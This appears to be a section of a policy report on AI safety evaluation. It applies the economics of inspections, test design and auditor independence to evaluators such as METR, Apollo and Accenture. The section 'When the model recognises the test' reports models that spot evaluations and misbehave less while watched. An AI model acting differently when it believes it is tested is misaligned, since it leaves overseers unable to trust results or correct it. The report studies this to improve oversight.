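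The choice of inspector can matter as much as the timing of the inspection. In Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, attribute this partly to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about and partly to inspectors paying closer attention on their first visit.

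However, some evidence favors announced checks. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* reports that announced visits seemed to help managers take control of food safety themselves. An inspector who comes to teach will want the manager there, which requires notice.

Drug factories should offer the best comparison of announced and unannounced checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally inspected American plants without warning but told foreign ones in advance. In March 2022 it began a pilot in India, later extended to China, to compare the two approaches. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the FDA planned about 250 inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and about 250 with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the short-notice inspections but only 32 of the long-notice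 ones, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

The pilot has at least shown the practical difficulties of unannounced inspections. The FDA sent two investigators to each for safety reasons, although most earlier inspections had needed only one. In the first phase in India, one plant had closed down and another told the investigators it wasn't ready. Both times the FDA sent the investigators to a different plant the next day.

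On 6 May 2025, before the full results were in, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). It said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance notice. This is a reason to inspect foreign plants more carefully, but it doesn't measure the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways.

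### When the model recognises the test

In AI, both the developer and the model can have advance notice of a check. A developer that knows the dates and scope of an assessment could postpone a risky training run until the evaluators left, or have staff read more monitoring alerts while they were there. OpenAI, for example, knows in advance which four claims Apollo's pilot there covers.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while a test was running. An AI model can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if no one designed it to, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests look artificial.

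In 2025, Joe Needham and four colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That year, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and these became much rarer in tests. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

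Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that thought, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect the results to reveal much about its behaviour elsewhere. These remarks may also understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

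Tests can badly understate a model's misconduct if the model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four in five tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. An evaluator that runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no misconduct, compared with less than 1% if the model recognised none of them.

A larger fine doesn't solve this directly, because the model doesn't pay it. A given version of a model doesn't change between tests, so it can't become careless as a restaurant can between inspections. Tests of it therefore inform rather than deter, and a regular schedule of one round for each new version makes sense, but the content of the tests has to be a surprise. The developer's staff can become careless at any time, so checks on them should come at random times.

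### What it costs to restore surprise

An embedded evaluator is the closest thing in AI to a monitor that runs every day. Accounts, hardware and security clearance are expensive to set up, but once they are in place, the evaluator can open a different file without warning and with little extra effort. This helps most when evaluators choose what to look at, as METR does in its OpenAI pilot, instead of working through an agreed list of questions.

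The Las Vegas restaurant case suggests that it is better to ask for several unrelated samples at once, because if the developer can see which records an evaluator opens, the first request warns everyone whose records might be next. Evaluators should also rotate, since a developer will learn the habits of people who sit in its office all year, as Florida's restaurants learned the habits of their inspectors.

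Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors seemed to have been shut down strategically. A developer that keeps its own logs could also leave strategic gaps in them, so evaluators should treat missing logs as a finding.

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on them. But the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and can record the questions as they arrive, so a test set may stay secret only until its first use. Replacing the set each time is expensive, particularly for dangerous subjects where few experts can write good questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were any good, and makes it harder for a developer to contest a false alarm. Publishing each set after it is retired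 would solve much of this. Even a secret question can look artificial, though, so a model may still recognise it as a test.

The surest way to keep a test from looking artificial is to sample real use. Regulators could have caught Volkswagen's cars sooner by measuring their exhaust on the road, and an evaluator can similarly read a random selection of what a model did for customers. But this intrudes on customers' privacy, and METR's broad access at Anthropic excludes customer data. Rare events also take many samples to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator must examine about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and by then the harm may already have happened.

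Developers can reduce that last risk by replaying old conversations, with personal details removed, through a new model before they release it. This works well for chat, where the model only writes the next reply, but less well for agents, which send emails and run programs. For agents, developers have to simulate how the outside world responds, and a model may detect the simulation.

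## What happens when the tested company designs the test?

Someone has to decide what a test will measure and how hard it will be to pass. In AI the developer has a large say in both, and even in the embedded pilots it usually agrees the scope with the evaluator. The developer can gain a great deal from these choices without lying about a result. Economists call this use of test design Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes's rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

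### Sixty approvals for thirty safe models

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the idea with a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run but must report all the results to the judge. To apply the paper's numbers to AI, suppose a regulator thinks any given model is 30% likely to be safe and approves a model only if that probability reaches 50%.

Without a test, the regulator rejects every model, and with a perfect test it approves the 30 in 100 that are safe. The developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe, so it proposes a test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. The regulator approves 60 models, even though it knows exactly how lenient the test is and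 every report is true.

The design is efficient for the developer. Every safe model passes, and a pass makes the regulator 50% confident that the model is safe, which is just enough for approval. If the test passed any more unsafe models, a pass would leave the regulator below 50% and it would approve nothing. Bayes's rule requires only that the regulator's beliefs average out to the 30% it started with, and they do, because it is 50% confident in 60 cases and certain the model is unsafe in the other 40.

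The regulator gains nothing from this test. If it rejected every model, it would make the right decision on 70 in 100. If it follows the test, it approves 30 safe models and rejects 40 unsafe ones, so it is still right on 70. The public may be worse off, since 30 unsafe models are now on the market instead of none.

A higher approval threshold forces the developer to offer a better test:

| Regulator approves at | Models approved with a perfect test | Models approved with the developer's best test | Unsafe models that pass the developer's test |
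|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% | 5% |
| 99% | 30% | 30.3% | 0.4% |

If the regulator requires 90% confidence that a model is safe, the developer's best test is almost perfect. A regulator that considers approving an unsafe model nine times as bad as approving a safe one is good still gains nothing overall, because the harm from the 3.3 unsafe models it approves cancels the benefit of the 30 safe ones. But a regulator that would privately settle for 50%, and can commit to requiring 90%, makes the right decision on 97 models in 100 instead of 70. It has to refuse approval even when a test leaves it 80% confident, which is easier if the threshold is in law. The threshold also can't exceed the confidence that the best available test can provide, or the regulator will approve nothing.

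The same thing happens in this report's first example. When an accident was five times as costly, an infallible test was worth 40 per system to the regulator. A developer-designed test would pass every safe system and 22% of the dangerous ones. The regulator would then approve 84% of systems and get none of the 40.

This assumes that the regulator would refuse approval without a test. If it starts out 80% confident that a model is safe and needs only 50% to approve, it would approve every model anyway, and an informative test can only reduce approvals. Frontier developers can mostly release models without anyone's permission, so they are often in this position, and the best test for them is one that can't change anyone's mind. Requiring approval before release would therefore change which tests developers want, even if evaluators learned nothing new about testing.

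### Do the conditions hold in AI?

The result holds only if the developer commits to a test in advance and reports whatever it finds, and the regulator knows the test's error rates. Kamenica and Gentzkow think drug trials come close to meeting the first two conditions, because companies must register a trial's design before they enrol any patients, and a trial that departs from its design doesn't count.

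AI developers commit to much less in advance. Several have published frameworks that tie release decisions to dangerous-capability thresholds, but they write and revise the frameworks themselves. They rarely announce a test, its pass mark and the number of attempts before running it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is closer to a registered trial because its four claims were settled beforehand.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same whether the developer must report its results or can hide them, because the regulator treats silence as a failure. This holds only if the developer can't forge results and the regulator knows which test it ran. In AI, outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran, so they can't infer failure from silence.

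The third condition is the hardest to meet. To learn how often a test passes dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run the test on models already known to be dangerous. The evaluator can train a hazard into a model and see whether the test detects it, but a planted hazard may be easier to detect than a natural one.

In the theory, a regulator can never do worse with a test than without one, but a regulator that is wrong about the test's error rates can do much worse. Suppose it believes that the developer's test passes three in seven unsafe models when the test really passes six in seven. It would approve 90 models in 100, of which 60 would be unsafe, and would decide correctly on only 40.

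### Many attempts, one score

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test unreleased versions of their models in private and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

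Scores on the leaderboard are noisy, so a company with many attempts can pick a lucky score. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

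It is less clear how much Meta gained, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of its private versions. In one of their simulations, testing 20 versions added about 50 points to the best score, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that companies have good reasons to test unreleased models. Their main remedy is to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

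A safety test would be dangerous if it let developers privately submit many versions of a model and report only one. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A developer that submits 27 versions has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass, if the results are independent. A regulator that saw only the pass would take it as strong evidence of safety, though it would ignore the pass if it knew about all 27 attempts.

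Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which the leaderboard sells extra attempts. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet and four kinds of investor. Each developer has true abilities in six areas, such as coding and safety, which the other participants can't see. The developers, the regulator and the investors are controlled by language models (mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6) in some runs and by simple rules in others.

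In a simulation where developers could buy up to ten submissions a round, the average gap between published scores and how well the models served customers grew by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase is what one would expect, but this result comes from only two runs in which language models made the decisions. The market also became less concentrated in those runs, while 30 rule-based runs gave weak evidence of the opposite. The paid version also gave developers early access to new tests and extra money to spend on submissions, so the simulation can't show which change mattered.

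### Deciding when to stop

A developer that controls when testing ends can get the same advantage without hiding anything. In 2019 Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani studied a sponsor, such as a drug company, that gradually gathers costly evidence in full view of a regulator.

The same regulator starts out 30% confident that the model is safe and approves it at 50%. If evidence is nearly free and arrives in small pieces, the developer keeps testing until the regulator either reaches 50% or becomes certain that the model is unsafe. Because the regulator's average confidence across all possible results must stay at 30%, it reaches 50% in 60% of cases, the same as with the designed test. If testing is expensive enough that the developer stops once the regulator's confidence falls to 10%, the chance of approval is 50%.

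A regulator can respond by committing to a higher standard, but if it is too high the sponsor won't start the research. Henry and Ottaviani concluded that when research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving the sponsor in control of it.

The problem is worse if the regulator sees only a final report. A developer that checks its data after each of five batches, and stops as soon as the result passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, will find a false positive more than twice as often as that threshold implies. In tests for dangerous abilities, the developer is tempted to stop early, because another month of testing might draw out a skill that the model didn't show in the first. An evaluator's report should therefore state who ended the testing and why.

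### Why certificates say so little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that even an outside certifier, if it has no competitors, may do best by revealing only whether quality clears a minimal standard.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only the sellers know what each is worth. The certifier charges just under $50 and labels every product it tests. Buyers assume an unlabelled product is worthless, so every seller pays for the label. Because every product has one, buyers learn nothing from it and pay $50, the average value of all products. The certifier keeps nearly all the value. If some products were harmful, it would refuse to label those, but it would have no reason to distinguish between the rest.

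A single licensed body could end up refusing certificates only to plainly dangerous AI models, giving barely acceptable models the same certificate as excellent ones. Nonprofits that take no fee, such as METR, have less reason to do this. Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, although competing certifiers may try to win clients by being lenient.

Sellers who pick their own tests also choose easy ones. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who doesn't yet know its product's quality and secretly chooses a test. The test sometimes produces no result to show, so a seller who fails can pretend it got none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller shows them the result.

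With the same products, and a test that comes back blank one time in four, sellers would set the pass mark at $33. A pass mark of $58 would make prices track true quality most closely, but sellers wouldn't stick to it. If buyers expected that mark, they would pay about $37 for a product with no certificate, so a seller could gain by secretly switching to an easier test that also certified products worth between $37 and $58. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum standard.

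DeMarzo and colleagues also considered sellers who know something about their product before they choose a test. Those with good news can prove it by choosing a harder test. A frontier developer that turns down a demanding test and publishes the results of an easy one therefore reveals some of what it knows, provided outsiders know the demanding one was available.

### Tests the developer can fake

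So far this section has assumed that the developer chooses the test but does not tamper with it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) worked out the best test when the tested party can secretly fake its results at a cost, as Volkswagen did.

Suppose that models have true safety scores between −100 and 100, and that the regulator wants to approve those above zero. Approval is worth $100m to the developer, and each point it fakes costs $2m. If the pass mark is zero, developers of models with true scores as low as −50 will fake a pass. If the pass mark is 50, the developer of an unsafe model would have to fake more than 50 points, which costs more than approval is worth. Developers of safe models with true scores between 0 and 50 will still fake the difference, but the regulator is happy with this because it ends up approving every safe model and no unsafe one.

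If faking costs only $0.8m a point, even a pass mark of 100 is too low to prevent it, because a model just below zero could reach that mark for $80m. The regulator then does best to approve some failing models at random, so that their developers gain nothing by cheating. In this example it would approve about 20% of models just below zero and 12% of those at −10, but none below −25. A government seems very unlikely to do this with models that might help build a biological weapon.

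An AI developer that has seen the test questions can fake a score with very little effort. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when faking is free, a test is useful only if the regulator can detect the faking and discount the score. An evaluator could, for example, compare a model's score on published questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty.

Keeping the questions secret is another defence, and Dave and colleagues tested it in the main experiment of their simulation. When the evaluator kept its questions and their weighting private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on ten of the 13 benchmarks. It grew on the other three, legal reasoning, clinical reasoning and following instructions, in all ten language-model runs. In the simulation, a hidden test measures a slightly different mix of skills from the public one. The hidden clinical test gave more credit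 for general reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose although the models were no better for doctors.

Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. They set the hidden mix of skills by hand, and when they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the problem disappeared for clinical and legal reasoning in the rule-based runs. They also left out developers' internal tests of whether a model is safe to release, so the finding applies more to leaderboards than to safety testing. Still, an evaluator that replaces its questions should check that the new ones measure the same hazard.

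### Rules that keep weak applicants away

Developers can also refuse to be tested. In 2017 Frank Rosar studied how to design a test for someone who only partly knows their own quality, wants a good reputation and dislikes risking it. An exacting test may deter such people, so the designer has to give up some precision to get them to take part. Evaluators who depend on invitations from developers face the same trade-off when they negotiate access.

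Refusal to be tested can also be useful if the developers who refuse are those with unsafe models. Stephen Bates and three colleagues showed in 2022 how a regulator can set its standard of proof so that applicants with bad products lose money on average by applying. Suppose that testing costs the developer $50m and that approval is worth $1bn. If an unsafe model passes 5% of the time, its developer expects to break even, so a slightly stricter test will keep it away. The regulator needs to know the false clearance rate but, unlike the regulator in the persuasion example, doesn't need to know what proportion of models are safe.

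How strict the test must be depends on how much approval is worth. If approval is worth $10bn, the test may pass no more than 0.5% of unsafe models, which would be hard for any current test for dangerous abilities to achieve. The regulator could instead keep the 5% test and raise the cost of applying to $500m. A developer with a safe model that passes nine times in ten would still apply. However, this works only if developers know whether their models are safe, and an overconfident developer with an unsafe model will apply anyway.

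Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked which AI rules a scheme like this can enforce. In their version, a developer pays a fee for a licence that limits its earnings, and the limit depends on the test evidence. The scheme should make every developer that breaks the rule lose money on average and every developer that follows it profit. They proved that this is possible only if any random mixture of rule-breaking models also counts as breaking the rule, and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

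Many sensible rules fail that requirement. Suppose a model must refuse at least 75% of requests for help with biological weapons and at least 75% of requests for help with cyberattacks. One model refuses all of the biological weapons requests and 60% of the cyberattack requests, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule. But a developer that sends each request to one of them at random will refuse 80% of each type, and the regulator, which sees only the answers, can't distinguish this from a single good model. Checklists generally have this weakness. The regulator can reject any results that a mixture could produce, but then it also rejects the good model. Or it can set a standard for the average across both hazards, which a mixture of failing models can't meet but which allows a model to be weak on one hazard.

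The licence can also grow as evidence comes in. It starts at the fee, and each good result multiplies it while each bad one shrinks it, at odds that give a rule-breaking developer no gain on average. This helps with the stopping problem, because such a developer can't expect to profit whenever it stops. In a small experiment with image classifiers that told land birds from water birds, the fee was 15 and the licence was capped at 250. A classifier trained to rely less on the image background reached the cap, while a conventional one that often relied on it never earned back its fee.

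Each bird classification is either right or wrong, so evidence builds up quickly. Evidence about how often a model refuses dangerous requests would build up similarly. A rare failure, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work once in a million tasks, would almost never show up in the evidence, and a developer that ignored the risk would probably receive its full licence.

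## Why would an auditor paid by the audited company report bad news?

Even a well-designed test is useful only if the tester reports failures. Company auditors have a reason not to, because the company they examine pays their fee and can replace them next year. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981) is the standard account of how much power this gives the client. In a second paper that year, DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, argued that an auditor with many clients will often report bad news anyway.

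### Why losing a client hurts

Competition should leave auditors with no more than a normal profit, so it isn't obvious why they would mind losing a client. DeAngelo's explanation is that a client costs more to audit in the first year, because the auditor has to learn its business. Suppose an audit costs $1m a year, plus $0.5m in the first year for this learning, and the interest rate is 10%.

1. Auditors bid against one another for a new client until the winner expects only to break even over the whole relationship. The fee must therefore exceed $1m a year by just enough to repay the $0.5m.
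2. At 10% interest, a payment received now and every year afterwards is worth 11 times its yearly amount. The margin is $0.5m divided by 11, or about $45,000, so the fee is about $1.045m.
3. In the first year the auditor spends $1.5m and receives $1.045m, a loss of about $0.455m.
4. From the second year on, it earns about $45,000 a year above its costs. At the start of that year, all its future margins together are worth $0.5m.

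The auditor can't raise its fee later, because a rival would take over for $1.045m. If the client leaves, the auditor loses its $0.5m quasi-rent, but the client loses nothing, since the next auditor charges the same fee.

Bidding below cost for a first audit is known as lowballing. American regulators have worried since at least 1977 that it makes auditors compromise to keep the client and recover their losses. DeAngelo argued that lowballing is a result of competition, not a cause of dependence, because the auditor has already spent the money by the second year. The client has power over the auditor because future audits will earn the auditor more than they cost. The auditor can charge that much because it knows the client's business and its rivals don't.

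Banning lowballing could even make auditors more dependent. If every new auditor had to charge at least $1.5m in the first year, the current auditor could charge almost as much every year, and its quasi-rent would be 11 times larger. Rivals would then offer free services to win new clients. A single five-year term that the client can't cancel or renew would stop the client from threatening to leave, although the auditor would have to recover the $0.5m within those five years.

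| Rule | First-year fee | Later fee | What the auditor loses if the client leaves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | $1.045m | $1.045m | $0.5m |
| No bids below cost | $1.5m | Up to $1.5m | Up to $5.5m |
| One fixed five-year term | $1.12m | $1.12m | The client can't leave |

DeAngelo's model also allows for the client's cost of changing auditors, such as the time its staff spend explaining the business to a new one. If this cost is $0.2m, a new auditor has to charge $0.2m less than the current one to win the client. The first-year fee falls to about $0.86m and later fees rise to about $1.06m, which makes the first-year discount visible. The auditor's quasi-rent rises to $0.7m, but the client now also loses something by leaving.

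It is less certain how well this describes real audits. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown that auditors have significant learning costs. *What does an audit really cost?*, which used regional audit firms' own cost records, points out that a first-year discount doesn't prove that the fee is below cost. Significant learning costs are more plausible in frontier AI, where an embedded evaluator needs security clearance and hardware, and has to learn how a company's internal systems work before it can find anything.

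### Safety in numbers

DeAngelo's second argument is that an auditor with more clients has more to lose by hiding bad news. Suppose an auditor has several equally valuable clients and finds something bad at one of them. If it reports the finding, that client leaves, and the auditor loses one quasi-rent. If it keeps quiet and someone exposes it, all its clients leave. The auditor therefore does better by reporting when the chance of exposure is at least one divided by the number of clients. That threshold is 1% for an auditor with a hundred clients and 20% for one with five. An auditor with only one client has no financial reason to report the finding unless exposure is certain.

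DeAngelo called the quasi-rents from all of an auditor's clients a "collateral bond", which the auditor loses if it is caught cheating. She concluded that big audit firms should be more independent than small ones. METR's website names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If these were five equally valuable clients, deterring METR from a false clearance would take a 20% chance of exposure, and the chance may be far lower for catastrophic risks.

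The 20% assumes that reporting bad news always loses the client and that exposure always loses all five. Both assumptions are strong. If bad news lost the client only one time in four, a 5% chance of exposure would be enough. If exposure drove away only half of the five clients' business, the auditor would need a 40% chance. Client size also matters. Under the original assumptions, an auditor that earns half its quasi-rents from one developer needs a 50% chance of exposure before it will report bad news about that developer.

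Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, gives a reason to expect other clients to leave an auditor caught covering up for one of them. A company in trouble wants a compliant auditor that everyone believes to be independent. When the deception comes out, the accounts of the auditor's honest clients lose credibility, and unlike deceived investors, these clients may have no claim for compensation. Similarly, a developer that relied on METR's reviews to show that its models were safe would have reason to be angry if METR had covered up for a competitor.

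Evidence on large clients is mixed. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) studied how the local offices of audit firms treated their biggest clients, whose fees they should depend on most. Among companies that might be in financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn publicly that a company might fail if it was a large client. Large clients also had less room to manipulate their earnings. The paper attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, since a scandal at a large client presumably does more damage.

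Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that hid much of its debt. Enron paid Andersen $52m in 2000, a little over half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen had too much to lose to risk its reputation for Enron, but it approved the accounts and collapsed soon after its client. The partner in charge of the Enron account had much more at stake in it than the firm did. An AI evaluator's independence may likewise depend on how its own staff expect to be paid and promoted after delivering bad news.

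### Would the client really leave?

A threat to dismiss an auditor works only if the client would carry it out. *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) shows that a quasi-rent, the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, is not enough to make the threat credible. The client gains from switching only if it expects another auditor to take a softer view and the disputed issue will matter again in later years.

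In the example where changing auditors costs the client $0.2m, suppose a clean report is worth $2m. If auditing standards are so clear that a new auditor has only a 5% chance of being more lenient, the expected gain from switching is $0.1m and the client will stay. If the standards are vague and the chance is 30%, the expected gain is $0.6m and the auditor should take the client's threat to leave seriously. AI evaluation has no agreed standards, so developers are closer to the second case.

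Arruñada cites studies from the 1990s that found companies were more likely to change auditors after an apparently harsh opinion, but the next auditor usually didn't give a softer one. This should discourage companies from switching, but an auditor that gives a harsh opinion still risks losing the client.

*Informationally motivated auditor replacement*, a 1991 paper by Ronald Dye, implies that lowballing should disappear where companies have to publish audit fees, because investors could then see how much the auditor stood to lose and would trust its reports less. Allen Craswell and Jere Francis tested this in Australia, where companies had to publish the fees. In 1999 they reported that new clients got discounts only when they moved from a smaller firm to one of the eight biggest.

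If Dye's argument applies to AI, evaluators should publish the value of everything a developer gives them, and outsiders should watch for dismissals. But developers can now avoid dismissing evaluators by keeping engagements short. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, and if it doesn't renew one, outsiders can't tell whether the pilot simply ended or OpenAI dropped the evaluator for asking too many questions.

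Rick Antle asked in 1984 what independence means if auditors care about their own income. His answer, roughly, was that an independent auditor responds to the incentives in its own contract and doesn't make a hidden bargain with the manager. By this definition, an auditor with a large quasi-rent can still be independent, because having income to lose doesn't mean it has made such a bargain.

The auditor's honesty also depends on who decides whether to reappoint it. *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (Lee and Gu, 1998) models owners, managers and auditors, and finds that lowballing can be part of an efficient contract when the auditor is also legally liable. If the owners control reappointment, an auditor that colludes with the managers will lose its future margins. The same $0.5m therefore makes the auditor more honest if the people who rely on the audit can take it away,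 and less honest if the managers can. In AI, the developer's management currently decides whether to reappoint the auditor.

### Paid auditors in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily observe when a real auditor hides bad news, so some have set up artificial markets in which volunteers buy and sell audits for money. Jeffrey Schatzberg and Galen Sevcik ran sixteen of them for *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence*. Their model assumes that audits differ in cost and quality, and that the current auditor and its client know more than outsiders about how these will change. It predicts both lowballing, or bidding low to win clients, and a loss of independence, even if changing auditors costs clients nothing. Sellers in the experiment did lowball, but generally not at the exact prices predicted. A later experiment by Brian Mayhew, Schatzberg and Sevcik found that auditors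 were less objective when the correct accounting treatment was uncertain.

Uncertainty also matters to psychologists, who think auditors can be biased without realising it. In 1995 Linda Babcock and three colleagues gave volunteers the papers from a lawsuit and told each one to represent either the plaintiff or the defendant. They paid the volunteers for accurately guessing the judge's award, which could be up to $100,000. Among volunteers who knew their side before reading the papers, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', even though optimism cost them money. The gap was about $6,900 among those who learned their side only afterwards.

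Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described similar results for auditing in 2002. Students acting as auditors for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company estimated its value, and were then paid to give a private estimate close to that of impartial experts. The seller's auditors gave private estimates 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors did. In another study, 139 professional auditors from a large firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounting than those who imagined that one of its business partners had.

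These differences come from role-playing, and people may be more careful when their professional reputations are at stake. But the professional auditors had nothing to gain by favouring their imaginary client, so real fees could just as easily make the bias worse.

In 2006 Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman argued that this kind of bias explains auditing failures better than corruption does. They described how an auditor who accepts a small, doubtful item one year finds it hard to reject a slightly larger one the next year without admitting the first mistake. Bazerman had made a similar argument in 1997 in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review that opens with the collapse of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain. Its auditors had failed to detect that it overstated its earnings by $985m over three years.

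If this view is right, DeAngelo's bond won't help much. An auditor that sincerely believes its client's explanation doesn't expect to be exposed, so the risk of losing a hundred other clients won't deter it.

There is some evidence that the bias can be reduced. In a 2002 experiment, Ronald King found that it disappeared when auditors felt they belonged to a group with its own norms. That might be a reason to prefer evaluators with a strong professional culture over consultants who move between many kinds of work. It could also be a problem for embedded evaluators if they come to identify with the developer. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's six-person team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This gives METR much better evidence, but the team will also interpret it while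 surrounded by people who believe their company is careful.

AI evaluators can easily make honest mistakes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of agents. "It's a mess," she says. An evaluator could reduce its bias by asking a second team to judge transcripts without knowing which developer they came from, though the team might recognize a well-known model by its writing style.

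### Free access as a fee

METR takes no money from AI companies and won't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from foundation and individual grants and gifts, with some from governments. In DeAngelo's model, an auditor with no fee has no quasi-rent, so it should be completely independent. But developers can offer benefits other than money, such as access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern about future access had affected how they drafted their Hugging Face report.

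One of these is computing. METR says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR (2026) revealed in August that an attacker had stolen its credentials and used about $600,000 worth of these tokens in three weeks. METR didn't notice, partly because its own work uses so many. It's unclear how much METR uses, but the stolen amount alone exceeds the entire quasi-rent in DeAngelo's example.

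METR could in principle buy tokens with donors' money, but nobody sells access to a developer's unreleased models, logs and staff. Access is therefore a larger quasi-rent than tokens for an organisation that exists to study such systems. It also brings publicity, recruits and influence.

Donations strengthen METR's incentive to report bad news. Suppose access to each of its five developers is worth 1, its donations are worth 5, and donors would leave if METR were caught hiding something. METR might lose 1 by publishing a bad report but would lose 10 if it were caught hiding one, so reporting is the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 10%, compared with 20% without donations. However, if donors give partly because METR has such good access, losing a developer might also mean losing a fifth of its donations, which would raise the threshold back to 20%.

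Critics also look at who the donors are. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR publishes its conflict of interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it can't avoid. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid review of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

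Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for evaluation, and the two companies also do a lot of other business. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity product that the two companies launched together. It has less reason to fear losing Anthropic than these links suggest, because it agreed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But that partnership would create a similar conflict if Accenture ever evaluated OpenAI.

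The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Much academic research suggested that the restriction had little basis. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando replied that the earlier studies' methods tended to hide any effect, and reported stronger evidence that auditors' dependence on fees from these services matters.

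Under DeAngelo's size argument, Accenture has some reason to report honestly, because a scandal over a false clearance could damage its name with thousands of clients. Suppose a critical report had a one in ten chance of costing it a partnership worth $500m, and exposure of a false clearance would cost it $1bn. Any chance of exposure above 5% would then make honesty the better financial choice. But most of its clients hire it to install software or run their back offices, and might not leave over a flawed safety report. If exposure cost it only $100m, the chance would have to be above 50%.

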